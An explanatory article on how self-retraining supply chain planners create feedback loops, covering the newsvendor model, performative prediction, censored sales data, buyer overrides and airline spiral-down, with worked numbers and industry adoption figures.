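# Supply chain planners that learn from their own decisions: feedback-loop risks, monitoring and human override

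## What a self-learning supply chain planner does

A supply chain planner is software that turns forecasts of demand into decisions: how much to order, how much stock to hold, when to start a production run, which route a shipment takes. Retailers, manufacturers and warehouse operators all use such software, sometimes with a person approving each decision and sometimes without. (Many companies also give the job title "planner" to the employees who work with it. "Buyer" is a less confusing name for them.)

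A company retrains a self-learning planner every night or every few weeks by refitting it on recent records of sales, delivery times and stockouts, which are periods when goods run out while customers still want them. The company then puts the new version to work. Retraining makes sense because tastes change and suppliers get slower or faster. But the records depend partly on what the previous version ordered, since a shop can't sell what it didn't stock. This creates a feedback loop, in which the planner's decisions change the records its next version learns from.

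Tracing such a loop requires three separate records. The recommendation is what the planner proposed. The executed order is what the company ordered, which may differ because a buyer overrode the proposal. The outcome is the sales, stockouts and delivery times that followed. Companies that store only executed orders and outcomes can't later tell the planner's mistakes from the buyer's.

### How much to order

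Suppose a shop sells an item with average demand of 100 units a week. Weekly demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, so it falls between 80 and 120 in about two weeks out of three. Each unit of unmet demand costs the shop 3, mostly in lost margin. Each unit left over at the end of the week costs 1, for storage and tied-up money. The planner has to decide how many units should be on the shelf on Monday morning.

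Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The way to solve it is to ask whether one more unit is worth having. With 100 units on the shelf, there is an even chance that demand will exceed them. An extra unit therefore saves 3 half the time and costs 1 half the time, an average gain of 1, so the shop should add it. Each further unit is less likely to sell than the one before. The gain reaches zero when stock covers demand in exactly this share of weeks:

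q = cu / (cu + co)

Here cu is the cost of a missing unit and co is the cost of a surplus one. The ratio q, called the critical fractile, is the share of periods in which stock should cover demand. For this item it is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Three quarters of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, so the best stock level is 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113.5. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio, with profit margin as the shortage cost and holding cost as the surplus cost.

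A perfectly run shop will therefore be out of this item by the end of one week in four, so a stockout alone doesn't show that the planner is bad. Shortages and leftovers together cost an average of 25.4 a week at a stock of 113.5, compared with 31.9 at a stock of 100. A manager who dislikes empty shelves could hold 133 units and cover demand in 95% of weeks, but the average weekly cost would rise to 34.6.

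All of this assumes that somebody knows the 100 and the 20. The planner has to estimate them from records.

### One trip around the cycle

Suppose the planner orders every Monday before opening and the goods arrive the same morning. It can only order whole units, so the target is rounded to 114. Last week customers wanted 90 units, and 24 are left.

1. The planner forecasts. Its estimates come from past sales, and earlier versions of the planner decided how much stock was there to sell in those weeks.
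2. It recommends 90 units, the gap between 24 and 114. Unless a buyer steps in, that becomes the executed order. From this moment the week's sales figure can't exceed 114, whatever customers want.
3. The goods arrive and the company logs a delivery time. The entry describes the supplier, the route and the order size that the planner chose. The options it passed over leave no entry at all.
4. Customers come, and this week they want 130. The shop sells 114 and 16 units of demand go unmet. The sales record reads 114, which makes this week's demand censored: known only to be at least that large. With 140 units on the shelf, the record would have read 130.
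5. The stock system adds deliveries to opening stock, subtracts sales and arrives at zero. That figure sets next Monday's order, so this week's decision carries over into the next one.
6. The company retrains the planner. If nobody corrects for the stockout, 114 goes in as though it were the week's demand. The last two weeks then average 102, when customers really wanted 110.

The sequence of ordering, arrival, sale and carry-over is close to the one in Baek and colleagues' inventory model, where sales equal the smaller of demand and available stock. The one large difference is that their model reveals full demand even after a stockout, so its decision maker would see the demand of 130. This tests ordering skill cleanly but removes the distortion in step 4, so good scores are no evidence that a planner will still perform well after a year of learning from its own sales.

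### When delivery takes longer

Same-morning delivery keeps the arithmetic simple, but there is usually a lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving it. If the lead time is two weeks, an order placed today has to cover demand until next Monday's order arrives, three weeks from now. Average demand over those three weeks is 300. If demand in each week is independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of weeks, to 34.6. The same fractile then gives a target of 300 + 0.674 × 34.6, or about 323.

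That target is called the base-stock level. Each week the planner adds the stock on the shelf to the stock already on order and recommends ordering enough to bring the total up to the target. With 114 units on the shelf and 200 on order, it would recommend ordering 9 more. The part of the target above expected demand is the safety stock, which is about 23 units here and 13.5 when delivery is immediate.

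This calculation assumes that customers come back later for anything out of stock. When they go elsewhere instead, even the single-item problem is notoriously hard, and Baek and colleagues use an approximation called a capped base-stock policy, which also limits the size of each order. In their simulations, the decision maker is given an anticipated lead time, but the actual lead time may differ and some orders never arrive. If the planner for the item above assumes a lead time of two weeks and deliveries take three, its target will be more than a week's sales below the correct target of 427.

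### Who has the last word

Some planners only recommend orders, and a buyer must approve each one before it goes out. Others send each order at a set time, such as six in the evening, unless a buyer blocks it first. Fully autonomous planners send orders without waiting for approval, though people may review them afterwards.

A planner that places orders unless a buyer blocks them can end up acting alone, possibly without any manager having decided that it should. A chain with thousands of items in thousands of stores can't have a buyer read every order line, and if nobody reads the queue, the right to block an order has no effect in practice.

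Baek and colleagues tested different divisions of authority in a classroom inventory game. Each of 69 participants played three rounds based on real demand data, under three arrangements. Participants who saw a recommendation from a standard ordering formula and made the final decision scored 0.466 on a normalized profit scale. When the recommendation also included a language model's adjustments and reasoning, they scored 0.534. When the language model placed the orders and participants could offer strategic guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. With no person involved, the formula alone scored 0.376 and the formula with the language model scored 0.482. People therefore improved results when they made the final decision, but their periodic guidance had no visible benefit. The game was short, with only three demand histories and no hidden demand, so the exact differences shouldn't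 be assumed to hold in a real company.

### What learns, and from what

The simplest planner follows a fixed rule, such as "fill the shelf to 114", which changes only when an employee edits the number. Many other rules look fixed but have targets that change with the data. For example, the ordering formula in Baek and colleagues' study stays the same, but it recalculates the mean and standard deviation from all past demand, so its target changes. If a formula like this uses sales instead of demand, it creates a feedback loop even without machine learning.

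Periodic retraining does the same thing on a larger scale. The company refits a forecasting model on data from recent weeks, perhaps adding prices, weather and promotions, and replaces the old version. The model does not change between replacements, which gives the company some time to test it.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the ordering policy directly. The software tries orders, receives a reward such as the week's profit, and shifts towards orders that earned more. It doesn't have to contain a demand forecast to compare with 100. If it learns from live orders, it gets rewards only for the quantities it tried. Developers can train it in a simulator instead, but they have to build the simulator from historical records, which resulted from an earlier planner's orders.

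The newest kind of planner is an agent built on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that can read product descriptions and supplier emails as well as columns of numbers. The underlying model may stay unchanged, because the agent learns by writing notes to itself after each cycle ("demand for this item has softened, stay near 95") and reading them before the next order. These notes still create a feedback loop. A buyer can read them, which is an advantage over a table of model weights, but a note like this one doesn't show whether it is based on two weeks of data or fifty.

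Language models can improve ordering decisions. On a benchmark of 1,320 simulated ordering problems, 600 of them built from real demand data, Baek and colleagues scored the formula alone at 0.445 and a language model alone (Gemini 3 Flash) at 0.494. The score rose to 0.538 when the model was given the formula's recommendation and could depart from it, and was 0.501 when the model estimated demand and the formula set the order. The model was better than the formula at detecting sudden shifts in demand and lost shipments, and at using common knowledge, such as when people buy swimwear. It was worse at keeping track of goods on order, and it sometimes mistook noise for a shift in demand. Gemini 3 Flash is a lightweight model and stronger ones have followed, so these scores are a lower bound. The false alarms still matter because an agent that keeps notes would record them as real shifts.

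### How far autonomy has gone by late 2026

Companies are spending heavily on planning software but delegating little of their planning to it. According to Gibson (2026), in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*, the research firm Gartner expects that by 2030 only 5% of organizations that automate some supply chain planning will make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously. Gibson also describes a Gartner survey of 243 senior leaders at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in which 83% said their organizations had spent $3 million or more on automating planning.

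Other Gartner forecasts sound much bolder. Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on supply chain software with "agentic" features, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, will grow from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030. Food Logistics' *Supply Chain Management Software with Agentic AI to Reach $53B in Spend* reports the matching forecast that 60% of companies using supply chain software will have such features by 2030, up from 5% in 2025. Gartner (2025) expects 70% of large organizations to adopt AI-based demand forecasting by 2030. These forecasts are compatible with the earlier 5% figure because a company can have an agentic feature without letting it place orders, and can automate its demand forecast while a buyer still decides how to use it.

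Gartner (2025) attributes companies' reluctance to automate fully to opaque algorithms and a lack of trust in their output. According to MH&L's *AI to Resolve 60% of Supply Chain Disruptions Without Humans*, Gartner advises restricting full automation to low-risk decisions for now. It considers replenishment, the routine refilling of shelves and warehouses, among the easiest decisions to automate. This decision recurs every week for every item in the loop described above. Gieger and Metzger (2026) argue in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that AI agents can shorten the cycle of detecting, deciding, acting and learning from days to minutes. Metzger works for SAP, a software company with an interest in such automation. Both acknowledge that most supply chains still depend on people to carry decisions between disconnected systems.

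Large retailers are rolling out planners of this kind. Stroh (2026), in *Macy’s rolls out AI inventory replenishment tool*, reported from the company's September earnings call that Macy's is adding an AI "forecast overlay" to its replenishment and moving it from pilot to broader use. Dollar General's project is wider. Its vendor, RELEX Solutions (2026), announced in August that its platform would handle forecasting, replenishment and allocation for more than 21,000 stores, 34 distribution centers and about 18,000 products. The platform will also manage ordering schedules and lead times, so one system will both assume delivery times and make the decisions that produce them. Dollar General's chief executive told investors that the company was "still early in our AI journey", and Lowe's expects to finish its own RELEX implementation in early 2027, according to Retail Dive. Target started sooner.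 PYMNTS's *Retailers Lean on AI to Optimize Inventory* quotes a Target executive as saying in 2024 that its new inventory systems covered about 40% of the assortment. Gross (2026), in *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping*, reports that Gap, Ulta Beauty and Kohl's have also promoted AI to investors.

These are statements about plans and coverage. Macy's has named better in-stock levels as a goal, and Dollar General has announced a system it has yet to deploy. The clothing brand Reformation comes closest to reporting a result. Its new AI planning tool is helping in-stock rates, according to James (2026), in *Reformation implements new AI planning tool, helping in-stock rates*. The tool may well be helping, but a planner can raise in-stock rates just by ordering more of everything, as the move from 113.5 to 133 units did earlier, at a loss. A real measurement would compare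 the planner's total costs with those of similar items or stores on the old rule over the same weeks, and none of these company figures does that. In another Gartner survey, 55% of supply chain chiefs were unclear about the return on their AI spending, as Davison (2026) reported in *Chief supply chain officers unclear on AI investment returns*. Baek and colleagues made proper comparisons, but in simulations and a classroom where demand was always visible.

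The planners now going into thousands of stores will learn from records they help create, which can cause two kinds of failure. In self-caused drift, the planner's orders change the records that determine its next orders, until a shop whose customers still want 100 units a week is stocking for some other number. In entrenched error, the planner settles on a wrong estimate, and its own decisions keep evidence that would correct the estimate out of the records.

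## When repeated retraining settles and when it runs away

How far self-caused drift goes depends mostly on how strongly a planner's forecast affects the sales its next version learns from. If the effect is weak, the forecasts settle after a few rounds of retraining, but if it is strong enough, they drift further with each round. Settling is better, but a settled forecast can match the sales records perfectly and still cost the company money.

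Computer scientists call the general problem performative prediction, a term that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their example is a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on loans like that one. Perdomo and colleagues assume that each version of a model has its own data, the data that would appear if that version were in use, whereas developers usually assume that new data come from the same source whichever model is running. Retraining has reached a stable point when training on a version's own data produces the same version again.

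A prediction can push the outcome toward or away from what it predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) explains this with two hospital models. When doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death, the prediction helps cause the death, so the loop is self-fulfilling. When a hospital gives extra care to a patient because a model predicts they will soon be readmitted, the patient may stay well, so the loop is self-defeating. Supply chain planners can produce both kinds of loop. A high forecast may lead to a large display that sells more goods, while a low one may prompt a price cut that pushes sales above the forecast.

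### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose customers buy more of the item from the earlier examples when they see more of it. *Stack Them High, Let 'em Fly* (Balakrishnan, Pangburn and Stavrulaki, 2004) studies goods like this. In our example, staff display as many units as the planner forecasts and keep a reserve in the back room, so the item never sells out. About 40 units a week would sell regardless of display size, and each unit on display adds 0.6 sales on average.

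The company retrains the planner by least squares, which means choosing the forecast with the smallest average squared error. That forecast is simply the average of the recorded sales. If each version learns only from the weeks when the previous version was running, then:

next forecast = stable part + β × current forecast

In this example, average sales equal a stable part of 40 plus β times the forecast, where β, the strength of the feedback, is 0.6. This is a one-item case of the recursion that Hardt (2026) derives in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. A forecast of 150 produces average sales of 40 + 0.6 × 150 = 130, which becomes the next forecast. The following forecasts are 118, 110.8 and so on, approaching 100. A forecast that starts too low, at 60, rises to 76, then 85.6, and also approaches 100.

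To find the stable point, set the next forecast equal to the current one. This gives F = 40 + 0.6F, so F = 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100. Each retraining multiplies the distance from that point by β, so a gap of 50 shrinks to 30, then 18. The forecasts settle whenever β lies between −1 and 1. Here are four loops that all start at 150:

| Stable part | β | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 150, 130, 118, 110.8, 106.5 | settles at 100 |
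| 150 | −0.5 | 150, 75, 112.5, 93.8, 103.1 | swings, then settles at 100 |
| 40 | 1.1 | 150, 205, 265.5, 332.1, 405.3 | runs away |
| 210 | −1.1 | 150, 45, 160.5, 33.5, 173.2 | swings grow |

With a β of −0.5, a high forecast lowers sales, and the low forecast that follows raises them again. A buyer who saw only the sales figures might think customers were fickle, although they respond the same way every time. With a β of 1.1, the forecasts can't keep growing forever in a real shop, because the shelf fills up and the neighborhood runs out of people who want the item. Eventually extra display adds few sales, β drops below 1, and the forecasts settle, possibly far above where they started.

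Values of β just under 1 also cause problems, because the stable point is higher and takes longer to reach. With a stable part of 40, the stable point is 100 at a β of 0.6 but 400 at a β of 0.9. A gap of 50 units shrinks to less than one unit after 8 retrainings at 0.6 and after 38 at 0.9. A company that retrains monthly would need more than three years to complete 38 retrainings, and demand is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

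Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general condition for models with many parameters. Retraining converges to a single stable point if the training objective is smooth and curves strongly enough around its minimum, and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. For the one-item forecast above, the condition reduces to −1 < β < 1. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these requirements is not met.

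### How strong the feedback is in practice

The 0.6 in the example is realistic for some goods. *Estimating and Optimizing the Impact of Inventory on Consumer Choices*, which uses daily data from a large fashion retailer, found that 1% more stock of a product in a store raised its sales there by 0.62% on average. The effect held even where the store almost never ran out, so avoided stockouts don't fully explain it. This figure is a ratio of percentages and β is a ratio of units, but the two are equal at a stable point because sales equal the forecast there. A retailer that stocked these products in proportion to its forecasts would therefore have a β of about 0.62. Its forecasts would settle, but a lasting change of one unit in the stable part would move them by 1 / (1 − 0.62), or about 2.6 units.

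Other goods respond much less. *Shelf Management and Space Elasticity* reports field experiments in which an item's position on the shelf had a large effect on sales, but the number of facings (units visible in the front row) had much less effect once there were enough to avoid running out. So β depends on what the company does with a forecast as well as on what it sells. A planner that only adds or removes facings may have a β near zero. The loop could be much stronger in the same shop if the planner's forecasts also determine which items go at eye level.

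Adding inventory can raise or lower car sales. The effect is hard to measure because dealers stock up when they expect to sell more, so some of the sales that follow would have happened anyway. *Does Adding Inventory Increase Sales?* (Cachon, Gallino and Olivares, 2017) addressed this by using inventory changes that followed extreme weather at distant factories, with six months of data from 1,289 General Motors dealers. Sales rose when a dealer added a version of a car it lacked, such as a four-door among two-doors, but fell when it added another car of a version already on the lot. Sales may fall because shoppers who see several identical cars feel free to look elsewhere first, since one will probably still be there later. Given how dealers actually chose their stock, extra cars reduced sales overall.

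A company with a wide assortment could easily have self-fulfilling loops in one department and self-defeating loops in another, and an average β for the whole company would hide both.

### Accurate forecasts and bad orders

At the stable point of 100, the shop sells 100 units a week on average, so the forecast error averages zero. As before, each sale earns 3 and each leftover unit costs 1. If staff raise the display from 100 units to 150, the shop sells 130. The 30 extra sales earn 90 and the 20 extra leftovers cost 20, so the shop is 70 better off every week.

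The next retraining would undo this. The records show a forecast of 150 and sales of 130, so the forecast looks 20 too high. The new version forecasts 130, the one after it forecasts 118, and the shop gradually returns to a display of 100 and a lower profit. Each retraining makes the forecast more accurate, so a company that pays its planning team for forecast accuracy would reward the team as profit falls.

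The shop can easily check that 100 is stable, but not that it is best. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference in general terms. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but checking that it is the best one requires knowing how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce. For the shop, that means finding out what happens at displays it isn't using.

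A stable prediction may not be the best one, even when accuracy is the only goal. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the prediction. Suppose the chance is 70%, plus a tenth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 72.2% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. A prediction of 75% raises the chance only to 72.5%, so it is 2.5 percentage points too high. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.2000 against 0.2006, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

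The difference is tiny here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best models lie close together when the feedback is weak and the loss is well-behaved. But "best" in their theorem means the lowest loss on the training objective. If that objective is forecast error, the theorem doesn't bound how much profit a shop gives up.

Inventory researchers had found this problem years earlier. Cachon and Kök (2007), in *Implementation of the Newsvendor Model with Clearance Pricing*, consider a shop that orders once for a season and then discounts whatever is left. The newsvendor calculation needs an estimate of what a leftover unit will sell for, and the obvious choice is the average price from past clearances. But a larger order leaves more to clear, which forces a deeper discount. If 20 leftover coats sell for 50 each and 21 sell for 49 each, the last coat adds only 29 to revenue, not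 the 49 that the average suggests, because the shop also takes 1 less for each of the other 20.

Cachon and Kök prove that a shop using the average revenue per leftover unit has exactly one stable point, and that it orders too much there. At that point, the clearance value the shop assumed equals the one it observes, so its records show no sign of a mistake. In their numerical experiments, repeated re-estimation reached this point from every starting value. The shop would reach the best order if it instead used the revenue from one additional leftover unit. That additional revenue is hard to estimate from ordinary records because each season yields only one order and one clearance.

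Loops can also settle on too small an order. Cachon and Kök describe earlier work by Dana and Petruzzi in which better availability attracts more customers. A shop that ignores this effect settles on too little stock, much like the shop with the display. *Newsvendor-type models with decision-dependent uncertainty* (Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2012) gives conditions under which repeated refitting converges, and shows that the final decisions can be arbitrarily bad even when the model appears to fit the observed data. Without some knowledge of how orders affect outcomes, a manager can't use forecast error to bound the loss.

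### Decisions that switch at a cutoff

So far a slightly higher forecast has meant a slightly larger display, but many shop decisions are all-or-nothing. Suppose an item sells 60 units a week from an ordinary shelf and 110 from a display at the end of the aisle. The shop gives a display to every item with a forecast of 80 or more. If the launch forecast is 70, the item stays on the shelf, sells 60 and never gets a display. If the launch forecast is 90, it gets the display, sells 110 and keeps it. Retraining therefore settles on a forecast of either 60 or 110, depending on the launch forecast, which was a guess made before the first sale. Either forecast is stable and accurate, but a planner that settles on 60 has an entrenched error about what the item could sell with a display.

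Now suppose the shop reverses the rule and promotes items with forecasts below 80. The item again sells 110 with a promotion and 60 without one. A forecast of 60 triggers a promotion, and sales rise to 110. The next version forecasts 110, so the shop drops the promotion and sales fall to 60. This cycle repeats indefinitely because there is no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

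Cutoffs like these are a serious problem for the original theory. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call its restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". They propose choosing at random among several versions of a model instead. They show that some random mixture is always stable, meaning that no single version would have had a lower average error on the pooled records.

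For the promoted item, one such mixture forecasts just under 80 in 40% of weeks and exactly 80 in the rest. Average sales are then 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 60 = 80, which matches the forecast. But the forecast is about 30 too low in each promoted week and 20 too high in each of the remaining weeks, so this kind of stability is nearly useless for ordering. Finding a mixture can also take a long time. The number of versions a company must try grows roughly in proportion to the number of model parameters, so a planner with 1,000 parameters and weekly retraining might need about 20 years.

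A more practical fix is to forecast sales separately with and without the promotion. The two forecasts, 110 and 60, stay correct whatever the shop decides, which removes the loop. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention the same idea for bank loans, where the model would predict the risk of default at a given interest rate. The company has to record which weeks had promotions, and it needs data from weeks with and without them.

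### Stopping a runaway loop with a penalty

When the feedback is smooth but too strong, Hardt's remedy is to make the planner underreact to its own sales records. The developer adds a penalty to the training objective, equal to δ times the square of the forecast, so that a large forecast scores worse even if it is accurate. Developers often use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise. Here the penalty weakens the feedback. The forecast that minimizes squared error plus penalty is average sales divided by 1 + δ, which changes the recursion to:

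next forecast = (stable part + β × current forecast) / (1 + δ)

The forecasts now settle whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and they settle at the stable part divided by 1 + δ − β. In the runaway loop, where the stable part is 40 and β is 1.1, setting δ to 0.5 makes the forecasts fall from 150 to 136.7, then to 126.9, and on toward 100.

The penalty permanently biases the forecast. At the stable point of 100 units on display, customers buy 40 + 1.1 × 100 = 150, so the forecast stays a third below actual sales however long the company retrains. The stable point also depends heavily on the size of the penalty. A δ of 0.2 gives a forecast of 400 and sales of 480. A δ of twice β, which Hardt mentions as a safe choice, gives a forecast of 19 and sales of 61. All three settings stop the runaway, so the company can't choose among them by checking whether the forecast converges.

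Multiplying the forecast by 1 + δ removes the bias and correctly predicts sales of 150. The shop still has to display only 100 units, while holding enough in the back room to sell 150. If staff use 150 to set the display, they cancel the penalty and the runaway starts again.

If a loop would have settled anyway, the penalty lowers its forecast needlessly. With a β of 0.6, for example, a δ of 0.5 lowers the stable forecast from 100 to 44. Hardt gives a formula for recovering the original stable point from β, which a company can estimate from successive versions of the planner. The formula returns 100 for this loop and −400 for the runaway loop. Although −400 is mathematically valid, an order can't be negative, so the runaway loop has no sensible original level to recover.

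Hardt argues that retraining with a suitable penalty preserves the relative strength of stable signals even when the feedback is much stronger than those signals. If β is the same for every item, all forecasts are scaled by the same factor, so their ranking is right. That may be enough for a video site deciding what to show first, but a shop needs quantities, and its items probably differ in β. Without a penalty, an item with a stable part of 40 and a β of 0.6 settles at 100. Another with a stable part of 50 and a β of 0.4 settles at only about 83, although more people would buy it regardless of the display.

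### Where the recursion stops applying

The recursion assumes a linear response, in which each extra unit of forecast has the same effect at 50 as at 500. Hardt extends the result to some curved responses by matching the training objective to the curve, but a company would have to know the curve to do this. A β measured around a display of 100 units is weak evidence of the response to a display of 400. If demand changes with the seasons but β stays within the limits, the influence of the first forecast still fades, but the planner may not settle at a single level.

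Hardt's result also requires shared support, meaning that the planner's decisions may change how often each kind of case appears in the data but may not eliminate any kind. Real planners routinely break this condition. Once a planner drops an item from a store, that store records no more sales of it, so retraining gets no new data on demand for the item there.

The worked examples use exact averages too, whereas a company retrains on a limited number of noisy weeks. Suppose weekly sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20, and the company retrains on one week at a time. With a β of 0.6, the forecast would keep fluctuating around 100 instead of settling there. Its standard deviation would be 25, higher than that of sales, because each random error carries over into later forecasts.

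Finally, the recursion depends on how much customers wanted, which the shop in these examples could measure because it had a back room full of spare stock. If the shop has no reserve and the first forecast is 60, customers want 76 units but the shop can sell only the 60 it has, so the next version forecasts 60 again.

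## How sales and stock records teach a planner to order too little

If a shop forecasts 60, stocks 60 and sells 60, the order looks right, and the shop has no record that its customers want 76. Ordering too much tends to correct itself, because the leftovers show up in the records and the next version of the planner orders less. Sold-out shelves are the best-known cause of this imbalance. Cheaper substitutes and wrong stock records have the same effect, but they are harder to notice because the system may log no stockout for the item that is losing sales.

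### Sold-out weeks

The item with average weekly demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 has a best stock level of 113.5. Suppose the company retrains the planner by calculating the mean and standard deviation of recorded sales, without correcting for stockouts, and the planner then stocks the mean plus 0.674 standard deviations. As in the earlier examples, each version learns only from the weeks when the previous version was running, and there are enough of those weeks for the noise to average out.

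With 113.5 units on the shelf, demand exceeds stock in one week in four, and in each of those weeks the record reads 113.5. Recorded sales therefore average 97.0 instead of 100. Their standard deviation is 15.8 instead of 20, because the cap turns all the highest weeks into the same number. The next version stocks 97.0 + 0.674 × 15.8 = 107.7, which caps more weeks, and so on:

| Retrainings | Stock | Mean of recorded sales | Standard deviation of recorded sales | Weeks sold out |
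|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113.5 | 97.0 | 15.8 | 25% |
| 1 | 107.7 | 95.3 | 14.2 | 35% |
| 2 | 104.9 | 94.2 | 13.3 | 40% |
| 3 | 103.2 | 93.5 | 12.8 | 44% |
| 4 | 102.1 | 93.0 | 12.4 | 46% |
| Many | 99.6 | 91.8 | 11.5 | 51% |

After the first retraining, each further retraining moves the stock level about a third of the remaining distance to 99.6, where it settles. Shortages and leftovers cost 32.3 a week there, compared with 25.4 at the best stock level. The forecast looks excellent because it correctly predicts average sales of 91.8. But the planner chose 99.6 to cover demand in 75% of weeks, and the shop sells out in 51% of weeks. A company can see this mismatch if it logs its stockouts, but not if it looks only at forecast error.

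The damage depends heavily on the critical fractile, the share of weeks in which the planner aims to meet all demand. If a missing unit is so costly that the planner aims for 95% of weeks, stock only falls from 132.9 to about 130.6, and the shop sells out in 6% of weeks instead of 5%. Stock rarely limits sales, so the records miss little demand. If a missing unit and a surplus unit cost the same, the planner stocks the mean of recorded sales. That mean is always below the stock level, because some weeks end with leftovers, so stock falls from 100 to 92.0, 87.4 and 84.2, and keeps falling. The items most at risk are therefore those with thin margins or high waste, where the shop has good reason to keep stock low.

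A planner can avoid this drift by using a quantile of sales instead of the mean and standard deviation. Suppose it sets stock at the 75th percentile of weekly sales. When stock is 113.5, sales fall below that level in exactly 75% of weeks, so the next version stocks 113.5 again. If the planner starts too high, at 130, it drops to 113.5 after one retraining.

If it starts at 90, however, it stays at 90. Demand exceeds 90 in 69% of weeks, so more than two thirds of the sales records are exactly 90, and the 75% quantile is 90 too. Any other starting level below 113.5 also stays unchanged. The planner can escape this entrenched error only by stocking more than currently looks best, to see more of the demand. Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013) analyze this choice as exploration in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*.

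With little data, the quantile planner also tends to lower its stock level. Suppose it retrains every four weeks and stocks the second-highest of the last four sales figures. Sales can't exceed stock, so the new level can't exceed the old one. The level drops if sales fall below stock in at least three of the four weeks. The chance of this at each retraining is 74% when the level is 113.5, and still about 9% when it is 90.

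### Deleting the sold-out weeks makes it worse

Sales figures understate demand in sold-out weeks, but deleting those weeks before retraining makes the estimate even lower, because they are the weeks with the highest demand. With 113.5 units in stock, average sales are 97.0 if the sold-out weeks are kept and 91.5 if they are deleted.

Chen, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring*, prove that this error always points downward. Write D for demand, A for the stock level and E for an average. Average demand is a weighted average of the weeks when stock was sufficient and the weeks when it wasn't:

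E[D] = P(D ≤ A) × E[D | D ≤ A] + P(D > A) × E[D | D > A]

Demand in the weeks above A is higher than demand in the weeks at or below A. The overall average lies between the two, so E[D | D ≤ A], which is all that remains after the deletion, must be less than E[D]. The proof also covers a planner that mixes in old data from a time when stock never ran out. If a share ρ of the training data is new, the planner's estimate is:

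(1 − ρ) × E[D] + ρ × E[D | D ≤ A]

This is below E[D] whenever ρ is above zero and stock sometimes runs out. A planner that starts with the correct mean and stocks that amount will therefore lower its estimate at the next update.

The proof gives the direction of the drift, but the size depends on the item. For the item above, a planner that deletes sold-out weeks before refitting the mean and standard deviation starts with a stock of 113.5, then lowers it to 101.4, 93.2, 86.8 and 81.5. At 81.5, it sells out in 82% of weeks and learns only from the other 18%. Its weekly cost is 63, about two and a half times the minimum, and the stock keeps falling. Old data reduce the drift but don't eliminate it. If half the training data always come from weeks in which demand was fully recorded, a planner that stocks its estimated mean settles at about 88 instead of 100.

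Chen and colleagues also ran this kind of planner in a simulation based on records of computing demand at Alibaba Cloud, where too little capacity hides demand just as an empty shelf does. The planner's orders drifted downward even though it kept replaying old data. The proof doesn't depend on whether the company stocks groceries or computing capacity.

Deleting sold-out weeks from the data is a mistake because it discards the one thing they show about demand, that it was at least as high as sales. Statistical methods can use that lower bound, and commercial replenishment software often does. Even then, the people who approve the orders can restart the feedback loop.

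*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines 20,787 ordering decisions for chilled meat and ready meals at an upmarket European supermarket chain, where buyers could change the software's recommendations. They ordered less than recommended in 8.6% of decisions, and a stockout in the previous week made such a cut 1.9 percentage points more likely. Buyers probably read the low sales of a sold-out week as low demand, so a recommendation that allowed for lost sales looked too big. The estimated chance of a stockout after a cut was 37% if the item had recently run out and 15% if it had not. Part of that gap would exist anyway, because items that have just run out are more likely to run out again even when buyers leave the order unchanged. But each cut also limits how much can be sold the next week, so even a planner with a good statistical correction for lost sales gets worse data.

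### When customers switch to something cheaper

Airlines met a related problem that can occur even when full-price tickets don't run out. An airline that sells seats on the same flight at two fares has to decide how many to hold back for full-fare customers. The usual method, Littlewood's rule, works like the newsvendor calculation. Suppose the full fare is 1 and the low fare is 0.7. Selling a seat at the low fare brings in 0.7 for certain, while holding it back brings in 1 if a full-fare customer turns up. The airline should therefore keep holding back seats as long as the next one has more than a 70% chance of selling at the full fare.

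To use the rule, the airline needs a forecast of full-fare demand, and it naturally looks at past full-fare sales. But some customers are flexible: they will pay the full fare if they must, and they buy a cheap ticket if they can. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, show how this leads to what they call the spiral-down effect:

1. The airline releases some cheap seats, and flexible customers buy them.
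2. Full-fare sales fall, although just as many people would have paid the full fare.
3. The airline refits its forecast to the lower sales and concludes that full-fare demand is weak.
4. It holds back fewer seats on the next flight and releases more cheap ones, which even more flexible customers buy.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), an early version of the work, includes a simulated flight with 100 seats. On average, 50 customers who will buy only cheap tickets arrive first, followed by 50 flexible customers and then 50 who will buy only full-fare tickets. The best policy is to hold back 95 seats for full-fare sale. The cheap seats are then gone before the flexible customers arrive, so those customers pay the full fare, and revenue averages about 96.5.

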